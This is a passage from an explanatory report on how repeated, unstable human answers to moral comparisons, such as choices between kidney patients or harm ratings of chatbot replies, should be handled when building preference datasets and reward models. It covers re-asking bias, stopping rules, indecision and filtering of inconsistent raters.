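Repetition also led people to say "same person" more often in each round, so their accuracy on photographs of different people fell from 78.7 to 69.5 percent. This drift was smaller in a second experiment with a week between rounds, but combining a person's answers helped about as much as before. A developer who repeats moral comparisons should check whether raters drift toward one kind of answer, because a majority vote will include the drift.

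### Noise that repetition can't remove

Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they study sorting with unreliable comparisons. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) analyzes a model in which each comparison is right with a probability of at least 1/2 + γ, where γ is a fixed number above zero.

If every repeat brings a fresh answer, a program can use an ordinary sorting method and ask for each comparison several times. It will almost certainly recover the whole order if the number of repeats grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of items. Longer lists need more repeats because they require more comparisons, any of which could be wrong. With q = 0.86 and seven askings per comparison, a sort using 500 comparisons would still get about five wrong.

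If asking again always gives the same answer, no method can reliably recover the whole order of a long list. Only the direct comparison between two neighboring items shows which ranks higher, and its one answer may be wrong. But comparisons with other items still show roughly where each one belongs. Braverman and Mossel prove that, for a list of n items, the order contradicting the fewest answers is very probably close to the true one, with no item out of place by more than a constant multiple of log n.

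In moral comparisons, asking about new pairs can sometimes correct an error that repeating the same pair can't. If someone makes the same mistake every time they compare Ann with Ben, their choices when Ann and Ben are each compared with other patients can still show which of the two they generally favor.

However, the mathematical result only partly applies to moral comparisons. A rater who misunderstands "harmful" will make related mistakes on many pairs, and those mistakes won't cancel out. The model also leaves out very close calls, where the chance of a right answer approaches one half.

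### The crowd within one person

Psychologists have studied whether people can improve their estimates by averaging several of their own guesses, an effect they call the crowd within. In a 2008 experiment, Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses had a squared error about 8 percent lower than the first guess when people guessed again immediately, and about 18 percent lower when they guessed again three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* and found that averaging helped in both cases.

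Averaging in another person's estimate usually helps more than asking the same person again. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009), 101 students estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Averaging a student's first estimate with a second one made without special instructions reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, while averaging it with another student's estimate reduced it by 7.1 points. When students were told to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again, averaging their two estimates reduced the error by 4.1 points.

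That instruction may not have helped as much as it seemed to. White and Antonakis pointed out in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* that students who received no special instruction repeated their first estimate 20 percent of the time, which pulled their typical gain toward zero on the original measure. On another measure, averaging reduced error by 5.1 years in both groups. Herzog and Hertwig defended the original measure in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), but accepted that the instruction's extra benefit depends on which measure is used.

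Telling raters to assume that their first answer was wrong would work poorly for a moral comparison. It would push them to reverse that answer, so their second answer would no longer show what they usually choose.

The largest study of repeated guesses, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), analyzed nearly 1.2 million guesses from a casino promotion about the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. The gain from averaging a person's first two guesses rose from 16–18 percent when they made both at once to about 30 percent when the guesses were more than five weeks apart. But even averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only about as accurate as averaging two people's guesses.

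Asking a person again can't correct their lasting tendency to guess too high or too low. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that, after allowing for learning, these tendencies varied about twice as much between people as each person's guesses varied around their own tendency.

Herzog and Hertwig (2014), in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, describe an old experiment in which Stroop had people rank weights by heaviness, some of them up to 50 times. The weights looked identical, so people couldn't remember their earlier answers. Combining one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as combining different people's. But repetition is useless if a person's answers barely vary. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, trained people to estimate how many asterisks were on a screen. After training, people gained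 nothing from averaging their own estimates, though they still gained from averaging with others.

### What changes when the question is moral

All these tasks have a correct answer, so a lasting personal tendency is an error. In a moral comparison, that tendency may be the person's moral view, which could be what the developer wants to learn. Averaging across people would then remove that view.

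In *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, people gave their own opinion of something and then estimated public opinion. Averaging the two improved predictions of how satisfied other people would be with it. This method could also help a rater guess what most people would consider harmful, but it would dilute the rater's own judgment.

The closest test on moral judgments measured consistency rather than accuracy, because there was no answer key. In the main experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then rated them again in the same short session. The researchers scored each person by adding up the differences between their ratings of equivalent cases, from 0 (fully consistent) to 25.

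| How people saw the cases the second time | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 |
| Side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 |
| Side by side, after reviewing their own consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 |

Seeing the cases side by side helped significantly more than seeing them one at a time. Having participants also review their own answers made no clear further difference.

The first row matters most for blind repeats. People became more consistent just from answering again, so their chance of giving each answer did not stay the same between rounds. If later answers are more considered, a majority vote gives the first one too much weight. But participants may also have remembered their ratings and adjusted them to match, and the experiment did not test whether the improvement lasted. When people had rated two equivalent cases differently, the difference was unchanged in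 the second round 30 percent of the time and larger 7 percent of the time.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the majority of a person's first three answers to a moral comparison predicts their later answers better than the first answer alone. The kidney studies already contain the data needed to test this.

### The same person, another person or a new pair

To learn what share of people favor an option, it's better to ask new people than to repeat the question. For the kidney pair described at the start of the report, asking 100 people once would estimate the share favoring Patient A with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 6 for asking 50 people twice.

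Van Dolder and van den Assem's reasoning can be extended to choices between two options. Let w be the ratio calculated earlier for hateful posts, offensive language and the kidney pair: how often one person's two answers differ, divided by how often two people's do. Unlimited independent answers from one person are then worth single answers from

1 / (1 − w)

people. This is about 1.7 people for the disputed kidney pair, 3.5 for labels of hateful posts and 5 for labels of offensive language. Even for the labeling tasks, two people's answers are worth at least as much as two answers from one person, so repeats make sense for this purpose only when suitable raters are scarce, as transplant doctors might be.

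Other people's answers can't replace a person's own when the aim is to learn that person's view, so the choice is between repeating pairs and asking that person new ones. The previous section gave reasons to favor new pairs for training a model, but new pairs are only useful if their labels are reasonably good. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated ones improved it steadily. The curation involved much more than repeated questions, so this doesn't show that re-asking works, but it does count against collecting new pairs without checking them. The project's trained annotators cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per comparison, so five answers to one pair cost at most $3.50. The weeks of waiting between blind repeats may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

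### How selective re-asking creates agreement

Re-asking can make data look more consistent even if nobody's judgment has improved. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose A or B each time they are asked, and a model predicts A. The developer accepts every A, re-asks every B, and replaces the old answer with the new one. Half of the first answers are A, and half of the re-asked B answers change to A, so A is recorded 75 percent of the time.

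If the developer re-asks once after a B and records A if either answer is A, someone who picks A with probability q is recorded as A with probability 1 − (1−q)². A person who picks B 70 percent of the time is therefore recorded as A 51 percent of the time. If the developer re-asks up to three times and stops at the first A, someone who picks each option half the time is recorded as A 94 percent of the time.

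A model trained on the new labels will learn a preference that nobody has. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75 percent share for A corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, although the true difference is zero. The new model will then predict A with higher probability, and its agreement with the labels will look like evidence that the re-asking worked.

The size of the distortion depends on how often people change their answers. In the MM-SCALE project, people reconfirmed moral ratings that differed from a model's. The share of ratings flagged for this check and the rate at which people changed them imply that fewer than 2 percent of all ratings changed, so the distortion must have been small. It could be much larger with blind repeats of close calls, which people reverse far more often.

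The simplest remedy is to keep every answer. If the evenly divided person judges 100 pairs, they say A to 50 of them and B to the other 50. Re-asking the 50 B pairs produces 25 more As and 25 more Bs. The full record then has 75 As among 150 answers, which is half, as it should be. The developer has to count individual answers, because taking only the latest answer to each pair brings the bias back. It's also best to fit each person separately, since people who often disagree with the model get more questions and would otherwise get more weight.

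The random repeats recommended in the previous section also help here. If people change unflagged A answers to B as often as they change flagged B answers to A, they are just wavering, and the flags are uninformative.

Before seeing any new answers, the developer should also decide when to stop asking. Otherwise it's tempting to accept a welcome answer immediately and ask again after an unwelcome one.

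### A stopping rule with an "unsettled" outcome

A majority vote always produces a winner, even if the person has no preference. The following rule allows for the possibility that they have none. The original answer counts as the first asking, and the repeats are blind.

1. Ask until there are three answers. If all three match, record that answer and stop.
2. If they split two to one, ask a fourth time. If the count is now two to two, record the pair as unsettled and stop.
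3. If the count is three to one, ask a fifth time. Record the leading answer if it now has four of the five, and otherwise record the pair as unsettled.

The table shows what happens if the answers are independent.

| Chance of the usual answer each time | Usual answer recorded | Other answer recorded | Unsettled | Average askings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no usual answer) | 22% for A | 22% for B | 56% | 4.1 |
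| 0.55 | 29% | 16% | 55% | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 56% | 4% | 40% | 4.0 |
| 0.86 | 87% | 0.4% | 13% | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% | 3.3 |

With q = 0.86, a simple majority of three askings gives the wrong answer about 5 percent of the time. This rule cuts that to less than half a percent but leaves 13 percent of pairs unsettled. If the askings are two weeks apart, three take four weeks and five take eight.

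The rule is less good at recognizing people who have no preference, since it records an answer for them 44 percent of the time. Requiring five matching answers in a row would reduce this to 6 percent, but it would leave more than half of the pairs unsettled for someone with q = 0.86. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false certainty might accept that, but for most developers it would lose too many useful answers.

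Applying the rule only to flagged pairs would bring back the bias from selective re-asking. Suppose again that the person is evenly divided and the model flags every B. The unflagged As all stay in the dataset after a single asking, while many of the Bs become unsettled and drop out, so 74 percent of the remaining answers are A. The developer should therefore apply the same rule to a random sample of unflagged pairs. If a similar share of those are unsettled, the single answers to the other unflagged pairs are no more stable than the original answers to the flagged pairs were.

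## What should be done with a pair that never settles?

How to treat a pair that never settles depends on why it doesn't, and researchers can seldom tell why from the answers alone. A person with no opinion and a person who is painfully torn both give nearly random answers.

The stopping rule in the previous section leaves many pairs unsettled even when a person leans toward one answer, so a developer who recorded every unsettled pair as a tie would lose that information. If a dataset held equal numbers of pairs on which people pick their usual answer 50, 70 and 86 percent of the time, people would have a real leaning on about half of the unsettled ones.

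### What an unsettled answer can mean

A person may give conflicting answers to the same pair for several reasons. One answer may be a slip that the person would take back on seeing it. The pair may be a near tie, as when the person values two kidney patients almost equally. The person may construct a preference each time, thinking mostly of dependents on Monday and of years of life on Thursday. They may have a non-attitude, meaning they have no view and answer only because the form requires it. They may misunderstand the task, reading "harmful" as "rude" one day and as "likely to cause damage" the next. Or they may understand the question and care about it, but still be unable to rank the options or to call them equal.

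The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers two years apart were only weakly related. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority held firm opinions and most of the rest answered almost at random.

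Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and blamed vague questions, which he argued make even people with firm opinions answer inconsistently. Once he allowed for errors in the answers, people's underlying opinions looked very stable. The errors were also only weakly related to education and interest in politics, although educated and interested people should have had fewer non-attitudes. But his correction treats temporary fluctuation as error around a fixed opinion, so someone who always answers by tossing a coin counts as having a stable opinion in the middle.

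John Zaller's 1992 account lies between these two. He argues that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones are on their mind. On this view, a changed answer reveals only part of what the person thinks, but it is neither meaningless nor a mistake.

The best explanation for why a moral comparison never settles probably depends on the material. Vague wording can't explain much of the wavering over kidney patients, since the pairs give specific details for each patient. But it could easily explain wavering over which of two chatbot replies is "more harmful", because the question doesn't say what kind of harm is meant or who would be harmed.

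### Two attempts at a diagnosis

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to sort unstable answers by their cause. Of the 44 PRISM cases mentioned earlier, in which one person scored identical replies differently, they classified 25 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 (32 percent) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unformed opinion. One constructed preference involved a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person scored 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers reasoned that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

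The classification depends heavily on how Ghafouri and colleagues read the content. They asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about an exchange, and if they couldn't think of one, they usually called the inconsistency a non-attitude. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges this way, along with seven of the eight about facts. The method largely guarantees this pattern, though they see it as support for their categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

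The 57 percent figure shouldn't be applied to moral judgments, because only four of the 44 exchanges involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those four as non-attitudes.

Abercrombie and colleagues instead sorted texts by how well people agreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. In their grid, a text is a matter of perspective if people disagree with each other but label it consistently themselves. If they are also inconsistent themselves, the text is ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers independently labeled the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels didn't predict the agreement figures (p = 0.26).

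The test may have failed because of the labels rather than the grid. Agreement between the two experts ranged from a kappa of 0.47 down to 0.02, which is hardly better than chance. If trained researchers can't agree on which texts are ambiguous, their labels can't confirm or refute a theory about ambiguity. Either way, a developer has no validated method for determining why an answer is unsettled from the text or from agreement statistics, and will usually have to ask the person.

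### Letting people decline to choose

People who are undecided can't say so when a question has only two options. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave 122 people 15 choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. They required 60 participants to pick a patient and let the other 62 "flip a coin" instead. The second group did so 30 percent of the time.

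A developer could drop the coin flips, which assumes that undecided people would have split like everyone else, or count each as half a vote for each patient, which assumes that they would have chosen at random. Neither method reproduced the answers of the people who had to choose a patient.

| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Required to choose | 83% |
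| Allowed to flip, flips dropped | 89% |
| Allowed to flip, flips counted as half votes | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time if forced to choose. Many of them seem to have had a leaning that they preferred not to act on. A developer who records a coin flip as a 50 percent chance of picking either patient will therefore mispredict what people do when they have to choose.

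Forcing people to choose can also produce stable answers that misrepresent what they want. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people must choose, they overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if allowed. Repeating the forced choice would probably give the same answer nearly every time, so no stopping rule would mark the pair as unsettled. The researchers suggest that forcing a choice in such cases biases the data against people who drink more than average.

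In a larger study, the same team looked at why people flipped the coin. For 29 of the 106 people who flipped at least once, the best-fitting model was one in which people flip when the patients are close in value. For another 22, it was one in which people flip when both patients seem highly deserving, and for 30 it was a neural network that offers no explanation. These counts are rough because the researchers fitted each model to only 20 of a person's answers, but they make it unlikely that near ties explain all indecision.

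The screen should therefore offer "equally good" and "can't decide" as separate answers. In the retirement experiment described earlier, students who declined to rank their options said they didn't know what they preferred three times as often as they said the options were equally good. Tired raters may also use "can't decide" to skip hard questions, so developers should check whether it becomes more common late in a session.

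Philosophers distinguish a tie from deeper indecision by slightly improving one option. If two patients are tied, giving Patient A a little more to gain should tip the choice. Someone who remains just as torn wasn't facing a tie. Suppose the improvement is worth one point in the Bradley-Terry model. A person who saw a tie should now pick Patient A 73 percent of the time, while a person who is still torn should stay near 50 percent. Telling these apart reliably would take about 35 independent answers, so the test works better for many similar pairs together than for a single one.

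### Matching the treatment to the cause

The table lists each cause with the evidence that would support it and a suitable treatment. It extends the advice of Ghafouri and colleagues, who recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, eliciting constructed preferences more carefully, and repairing the question when the measurement has failed.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
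| Slip | The person disowns one answer, usually on a pair that is easy for them | Correct the label and keep the original on file |
| Near tie | The person calls the options equal, or a small improvement tips the choice | Record a tie or a probability |
| Constructed preference | Answers change with the wording or with whichever consideration comes up | Ask about each consideration separately; record a probability |
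| Non-attitude | The person says they have no view, and their answers don't fit their other answers | Lower the weight or exclude |
| Misunderstood task | The person's explanation shows that they were answering another question | Rewrite the question and ask everyone again |
| Real indecision | The person declines to choose and gives reasons on both sides | Record "can't decide" and leave the decision to a policy |

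Recording a probability and lowering a weight may sound alike, but they have different effects on a reward model. During training, the penalty for a pair is

−w × [t ln(p) + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the model's probability for option A, t is the recorded share of answers for A, and w is the weight of the pair. The penalty is smallest when p equals t. If a person picked A three times out of five, t is 0.6, and training pulls the model toward a score difference of 0.41. If the developer instead records a plain "A", t is 1, and training pushes the difference up without limit. A low weight makes that push weaker but doesn't change its direction.

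An answer that may contain no information should therefore get a low weight, but if the person is known to be divided, their judgment should be recorded as a probability. Excluding a real tie would discard information about the person's priorities.

The developer should calculate probabilities from every answer to every pair, whether or not the pair settled. Pairs count as unsettled because their answers happened to split, so using only those pairs would make people look more divided than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such probabilities can be defensible when someone picks one option in, say, 75 percent of contexts. They object when there is no preference, or when the answers follow features such as wording and order that the model shouldn't learn.

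Even when indecision is real, a hospital still has to give the kidney to someone. McElfresh and colleagues note that many philosophers accept a coin toss between equal claims. But their results suggest that people sometimes flip a coin to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it. A lottery suits equal claims, but if people are avoiding the decision, a hospital might reasonably want a committee to make it.

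### What happens to models trained on unstable answers

Models are worse at predicting the choices of people whose moral judgments are unstable. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant in the kidney study on 80 percent of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose repeated answers and inferred priorities were both unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both respects.

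Much of that gap may be unavoidable. Even a model that knew each person's usual choice would be wrong whenever the person departed from it. If the unstable group departed from their usual choices 20 percent of the time and the stable group 5 percent, such a model would still show a gap of 15 points. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models learned the wrong priorities.

The gap was only five points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. But this pooled model made more errors than the individual models in every group, including the most stable one, so the small gap doesn't support pooling.

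Models can also fail to learn when people are undecided. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models released in 2024 and 2025 the same kind of kidney choices, with a coin flip as a third option, which the models rarely chose. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall, though some models were sensitive to the wording. Newer models may behave differently.

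The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from 132 people who had been free to flip a coin instead of choosing. The models had never flipped before this training. Afterward they flipped fairly often, but more than 60 percent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the people's flips. If people flipped about 30 percent of the time, as in the smaller study by McElfresh and colleagues, about 30 percent of random flips would have matched a person's flip, so the models did at best somewhat better than chance. A person might also choose one day and flip the next, which limits how well any model could do.

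Good probabilities don't help if the system doesn't use them when it acts. If a model gives Patient A a 51 percent chance and the hospital always follows the higher score, every kidney will go to patients like A. Dickerson and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models' answers when there was no coin option. People went against the majority's choice 17 percent of the time, while the models picked their own less common option 0.2 to 6 percent of the time.

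### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer could drop the people who produce most of the unsettled pairs instead of treating each pair separately. As mentioned earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues report flipped verdicts on 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts and a 13.2-point shift in average ratings, but the paper's appendix suggests both figures are too high.

In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11 percent of the 150. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6 percent is close to the two combined. Likewise, the 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much.

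A change in one verdict out of nine is still substantial, and there is a reasonable case for filtering. AI developers often have only a few raters per item, so one careless rater can decide the label. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, and mislabeling a dangerous request as harmless may do more damage than the opposite mistake.

Filtering out people who score as inconsistent can exclude a valid way of judging harm, because of how the study measured inconsistency. It had no repeated prompts, so the researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. On this measure, someone who rates everything about privacy as harmless and everything about self-harm as dangerous is consistent, while someone who judges each request on its details, and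 finds some questions about self-harm harmless and others alarming, can score as inconsistent. People who score as inconsistent also tend to be more lenient, so removing them would make the labels stricter.

Leniency alone doesn't show whether the inconsistent raters hold a different view. Random ratings average about 50, so a careless rater will look lenient on dangerous prompts and strict on harmless ones. Raters who really are more lenient should give lower ratings to both. A developer should compare raters' scores on both kinds of prompts before removing anyone.

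In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes also accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in inconsistency as differences between raters. Some of this is inevitable because some themes contain more varied prompts than others, but it suggests that removing raters often doesn't address the main source of inconsistency.

Repeating items would measure a rater's reliability more fairly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 are too few to rank ordinary raters by reliability. If a rater gives the same answer on 75 percent of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, which is more than the whole range of scores among the 16 people who labeled offensive language.

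Easy pairs are better for catching careless raters. People contradicted themselves on only 1 to 2 percent of easy kidney pairs, while someone who clicks at random would do so on half. A developer who repeats ten easy pairs and removes anyone who contradicts themselves on three or more will exclude about 95 percent of random clickers and fewer than one careful rater in a thousand. This rule also won't penalize people for being torn over hard cases.

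Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves reward models. Until someone shows that it does, it is safer to keep the full data and report results with and without the inconsistent raters.

### Which answer should count?

A developer who knew exactly why someone changed their answer would still have to decide which answer to use. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination, or neither.

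The advantage of the first answer is that the study hasn't yet influenced it. The person isn't tired, hasn't adopted a shortcut and has no earlier answer to defend. The first answer is also the best guide to what people outside the study would say. But it may be the least informed, because the person hasn't practiced weighing the considerations.

Preferring the latest answer respects people's right to change their minds, much as a new will replaces an old one. This reason is persuasive when the person has learned something or found a better argument. It is less persuasive for most moral reversals, which seem to be random fluctuations that asking again would often undo.

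Averaging a person's answers uses all the evidence and works well if they waver around a fixed leaning. It works badly if they have abandoned an old view, because it still counts a judgment they now reject. The average can also describe a position nobody holds. For example, a doctor torn between "never kill" and "save the most lives" doesn't think killing is half permissible.

Using the person's most reflective answer is attractive because a good adviser would want to know what someone thinks after seeing the conflict and considering both sides. But it is hard to decide what counts as reflection and who should design the process. People shown a conflict may also revise their answers to please the researcher, and reflection doesn't reliably remove the influence of question order.

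Keswani and colleagues say the right response depends on the cause of the inconsistency, for example whether people simplified their decisions because they were learning or because they were tired. For people who kept using many features, the researchers suggest either asking more questions until their preferences take shape, or following their current preferences and showing them the inconsistencies. Developers can't identify the cause from choices alone, so the researchers want them to collect people's reasons too.

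The answer also depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters when developers train AI systems on human feedback. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or the community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

How to treat an unsettled pair depends on the raters' role. If raters are extending the designers' judgments, an unsettled answer shows that the instructions don't cover the case, and the designers should decide it themselves. If raters are providing evidence of community views, the developer should record how people divide, including those who can't decide. If raters have authority to decide, dropping the inconsistent ones looks like taking away their vote. It would be more respectful to let each person say which answer stands, or abstain.

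Coyne argues that many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. A rater asked whether a reply is "harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own values. A rater who switches between these could give different answers to the same pair without changing their mind.

Moral philosophers face a version of the same dispute. Many test theories by reflective equilibrium, revising general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. If someone judges on Monday that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, and on Friday that the surgeon may, a principle that fits one judgment will conflict with the other. At most one judgment is correct. If the person has no independent reason to trust one over the other, it is hard to see why either should count as evidence for a theory. The problem resembles a disagreement between two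 equally competent people.

Defenders of the method can reply that John Rawls, who made it famous, allowed people to set aside judgments they made with hesitation or little confidence. Many judgments remain, since people almost never reverse their choice when one kidney patient has a much stronger claim. But philosophers often rely on hard cases to decide between theories, and some of those judgments are more stable than others. In the dilemma study, people reversed their verdicts on killing a patient for organs less than half as often as their verdicts on redirecting poisonous gas. A theory that depends on the organ case therefore has a somewhat firmer basis than one that depends on the gas case.

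Unstable judgments may still be evidence about how close two options are. If people keep switching between two patients, the simplest explanation is often that the patients' claims are nearly equal. Anyone who thinks one patient has a much stronger claim then has to explain why the same people keep choosing the other.
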